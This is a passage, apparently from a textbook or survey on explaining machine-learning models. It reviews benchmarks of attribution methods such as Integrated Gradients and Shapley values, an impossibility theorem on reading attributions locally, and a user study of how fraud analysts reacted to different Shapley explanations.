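When an explainer gives a strange attribution for a trained model, the explainer may have failed or the model may have learned something strange. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 neural networks by hand. Each network detects one pattern of atoms in a molecule, so the atoms that should get credit are known. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules.

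The networks are differentiable, but one version of their output step returns exactly 0 or 1 for every real molecule, so they have no more usable gradient than a decision tree. The other version returns an unbounded score. The table shows the average AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen atom from the pattern gets more credit than one from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Output of 0 or 1 | Unbounded output |
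|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.999 | 0.971 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| SubgraphX | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.536 | 0.534 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The last three methods were designed for networks that process graphs. The gradient is useless with the flat output. Integrated Gradients still works because the output of these networks, unlike a tree's output, changes continuously between the reference and the molecule.

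High averages can hide frequent errors. For the largest pattern, sampled Shapley values ranked all the atoms correctly in only 3 of 22 molecules, although more samples helped. Matuszek and colleagues also built a second network for one of the patterns, with extra layers that pass on irrelevant information. It gave the same answers for real molecules, but the share of perfect rankings from Integrated Gradients fell from 100% to 7.6%. The average AUROC was still 0.97. This is consistent with implementation invariance, which applies only to networks with equal outputs for *all* inputs. Integrated Gradients follows a path through inputs with fractional atoms, where the extra layers affect the output.

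PGExplainer, which trains a small network to pick out the important connections, also failed on one of the simplest patterns in six of seven runs with the best settings.

Matuszek and colleagues caution against using their benchmark to rank explainers, because the failures may be rarer or more common in trained networks. A further test, on a hand-built network with a more conventional design, supports this caution. Integrated Gradients reached an AUROC of only 0.71 on it, and sampled Shapley values reached 0.65. One reason is that this network represents oxygen by zeros, which are also the reference values, so neither method can attribute any of the output to an oxygen atom.

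### Why an attribution may not answer a local question

People often read an attribution as a statement about what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this reading can be no better than guessing. Their theorem concerns how the model responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. It makes four assumptions:

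- The attribution method is complete.
- It is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The feature is continuous near its current value, and some of the reference data lie more than $\delta$ away from it.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with a continuous, piecewise linear function elsewhere.

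Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy the first two, and neural networks of moderate size satisfy the last.

Now suppose a user wants to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and decides from the attribution alone. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of recognising each kind correctly, in the worst case over all such models, then

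$$p_0 \le 1 - p_1 .$$

A coin that ignores the model achieves $p_0 = p_1 = 0.5$, and no rule based on the attribution can beat it on both.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. If the explained income is 40 and the reference is 60, completeness forces the attribution to be $f(40) - f(60)$. The model's output can rise, fall or stay flat between 35 and 45 without changing this number, as long as $f(40)$ and $f(60)$ stay the same. Linearity extends the argument to any number of features in a model that adds up single-feature functions. Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any attribution.

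The theorem as stated doesn't cover tree ensembles, because they have no sloping pieces. But the argument also works with steps, since one extra threshold between 45 and 60 can set $f(60)$ to any value.

In the loan model, staying in his job won't get our applicant the loan, because changing years alone never raises his score above 1. He might misread the explanation and conclude that it will, because years in the job gets 1 of the 5 points. A zero can also mislead. Income gets no credit relative to the applicant with zeros everywhere, yet raising it to 50 adds a point.

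The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not show that attributions are uninformative about a typical trained model, which may be simpler than the class allows. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond the worst case. For the family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and under mild conditions on the reference data, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25 to 50% of models. They also trained ten neural networks, but no tree ensembles, on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature increases the output, and if the output depends on that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on both questions. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images.

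They propose defining the question and then querying the model directly. In their experiments, they found the true answers by evaluating the model on 20 copies of each input that differed only in the feature of interest. For our applicant, we can find out whether waiting would help by querying the model 40 times, with 1 to 40 years in the job. Testing ten features with 20 queries each takes 200 queries, which is practical for most models.

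Direct queries also have limits. They can miss a jump in the prediction between two tested values, and changing one feature at a time misses combinations such as an income of 50 with a debt ratio of 29. Attributions still work for dividing the difference between two predictions among features, but testing a particular change is a better way to learn its effect.

### When two methods disagree

Disagreement between attribution methods, such as Krishna and colleagues found, can be a warning sign when the methods are meant to compute the same quantity. KernelSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP estimate the same quantity if they use the same references, so a difference between them beyond sampling noise indicates an error. For the loan model, the Shapley values and the crossing sum differ even though both are exact, because they are different quantities.

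Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a similar pattern among their eight versions of the Shapley value, whose rankings fell into families. Rankings from marginal draws agreed with those from a version that draws every absent feature separately, whereas rankings from conditional draws differed from both. An average of such attributions would not be a valid answer to any of the underlying questions, so it is better to pick one definition in advance. Agreement is only weak evidence of fidelity, because two methods that query the model on the same impossible hybrids can be misleading in the same way.

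### What users did with the explanations

The same study tested whether the choice of version matters to the people who read the explanations. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, deciding in each whether the case was risky. They saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with a short verbal reason for each. The models were logistic regressions and LightGBM tree ensembles.

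The table shows odds ratios for accuracy, confidence and clarity. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means higher odds than without an explanation, and for clarity it means higher odds than for the average explanation. The deletion score measures how slowly the model's predictions become uncertain as features are removed, so lower is better.

| Version | Deletion score | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
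|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference of zeros | 0.11 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Reference of averages | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual references | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy or sped up decisions on the slowest cases. But conditional draws, counterfactual references and average references made participants clearly more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more than its performance justifies. The risk is plausible, although the results don't show that decisions got worse. Participants in every condition also saw the model's score, which may have left little for an explanation to add.

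The two versions that raised participants' confidence most were also the least accurately computed. The study trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values so that it could produce explanations within milliseconds. The predicted top feature matched the one from a careful KernelSHAP calculation using the same definition in 63% of cases for conditional draws and 53% for counterfactual references, compared with 90% for the reference of zeros.

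Standard metrics did not predict these reactions. The reference of zeros had the best deletion score and the lowest clarity rating. After adjusting for case difficulty and participant experience, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that no metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. Deletion scores and similar metrics can help a developer find errors in an attribution, but only a test with users can show whether the attribution helps the person reading it.
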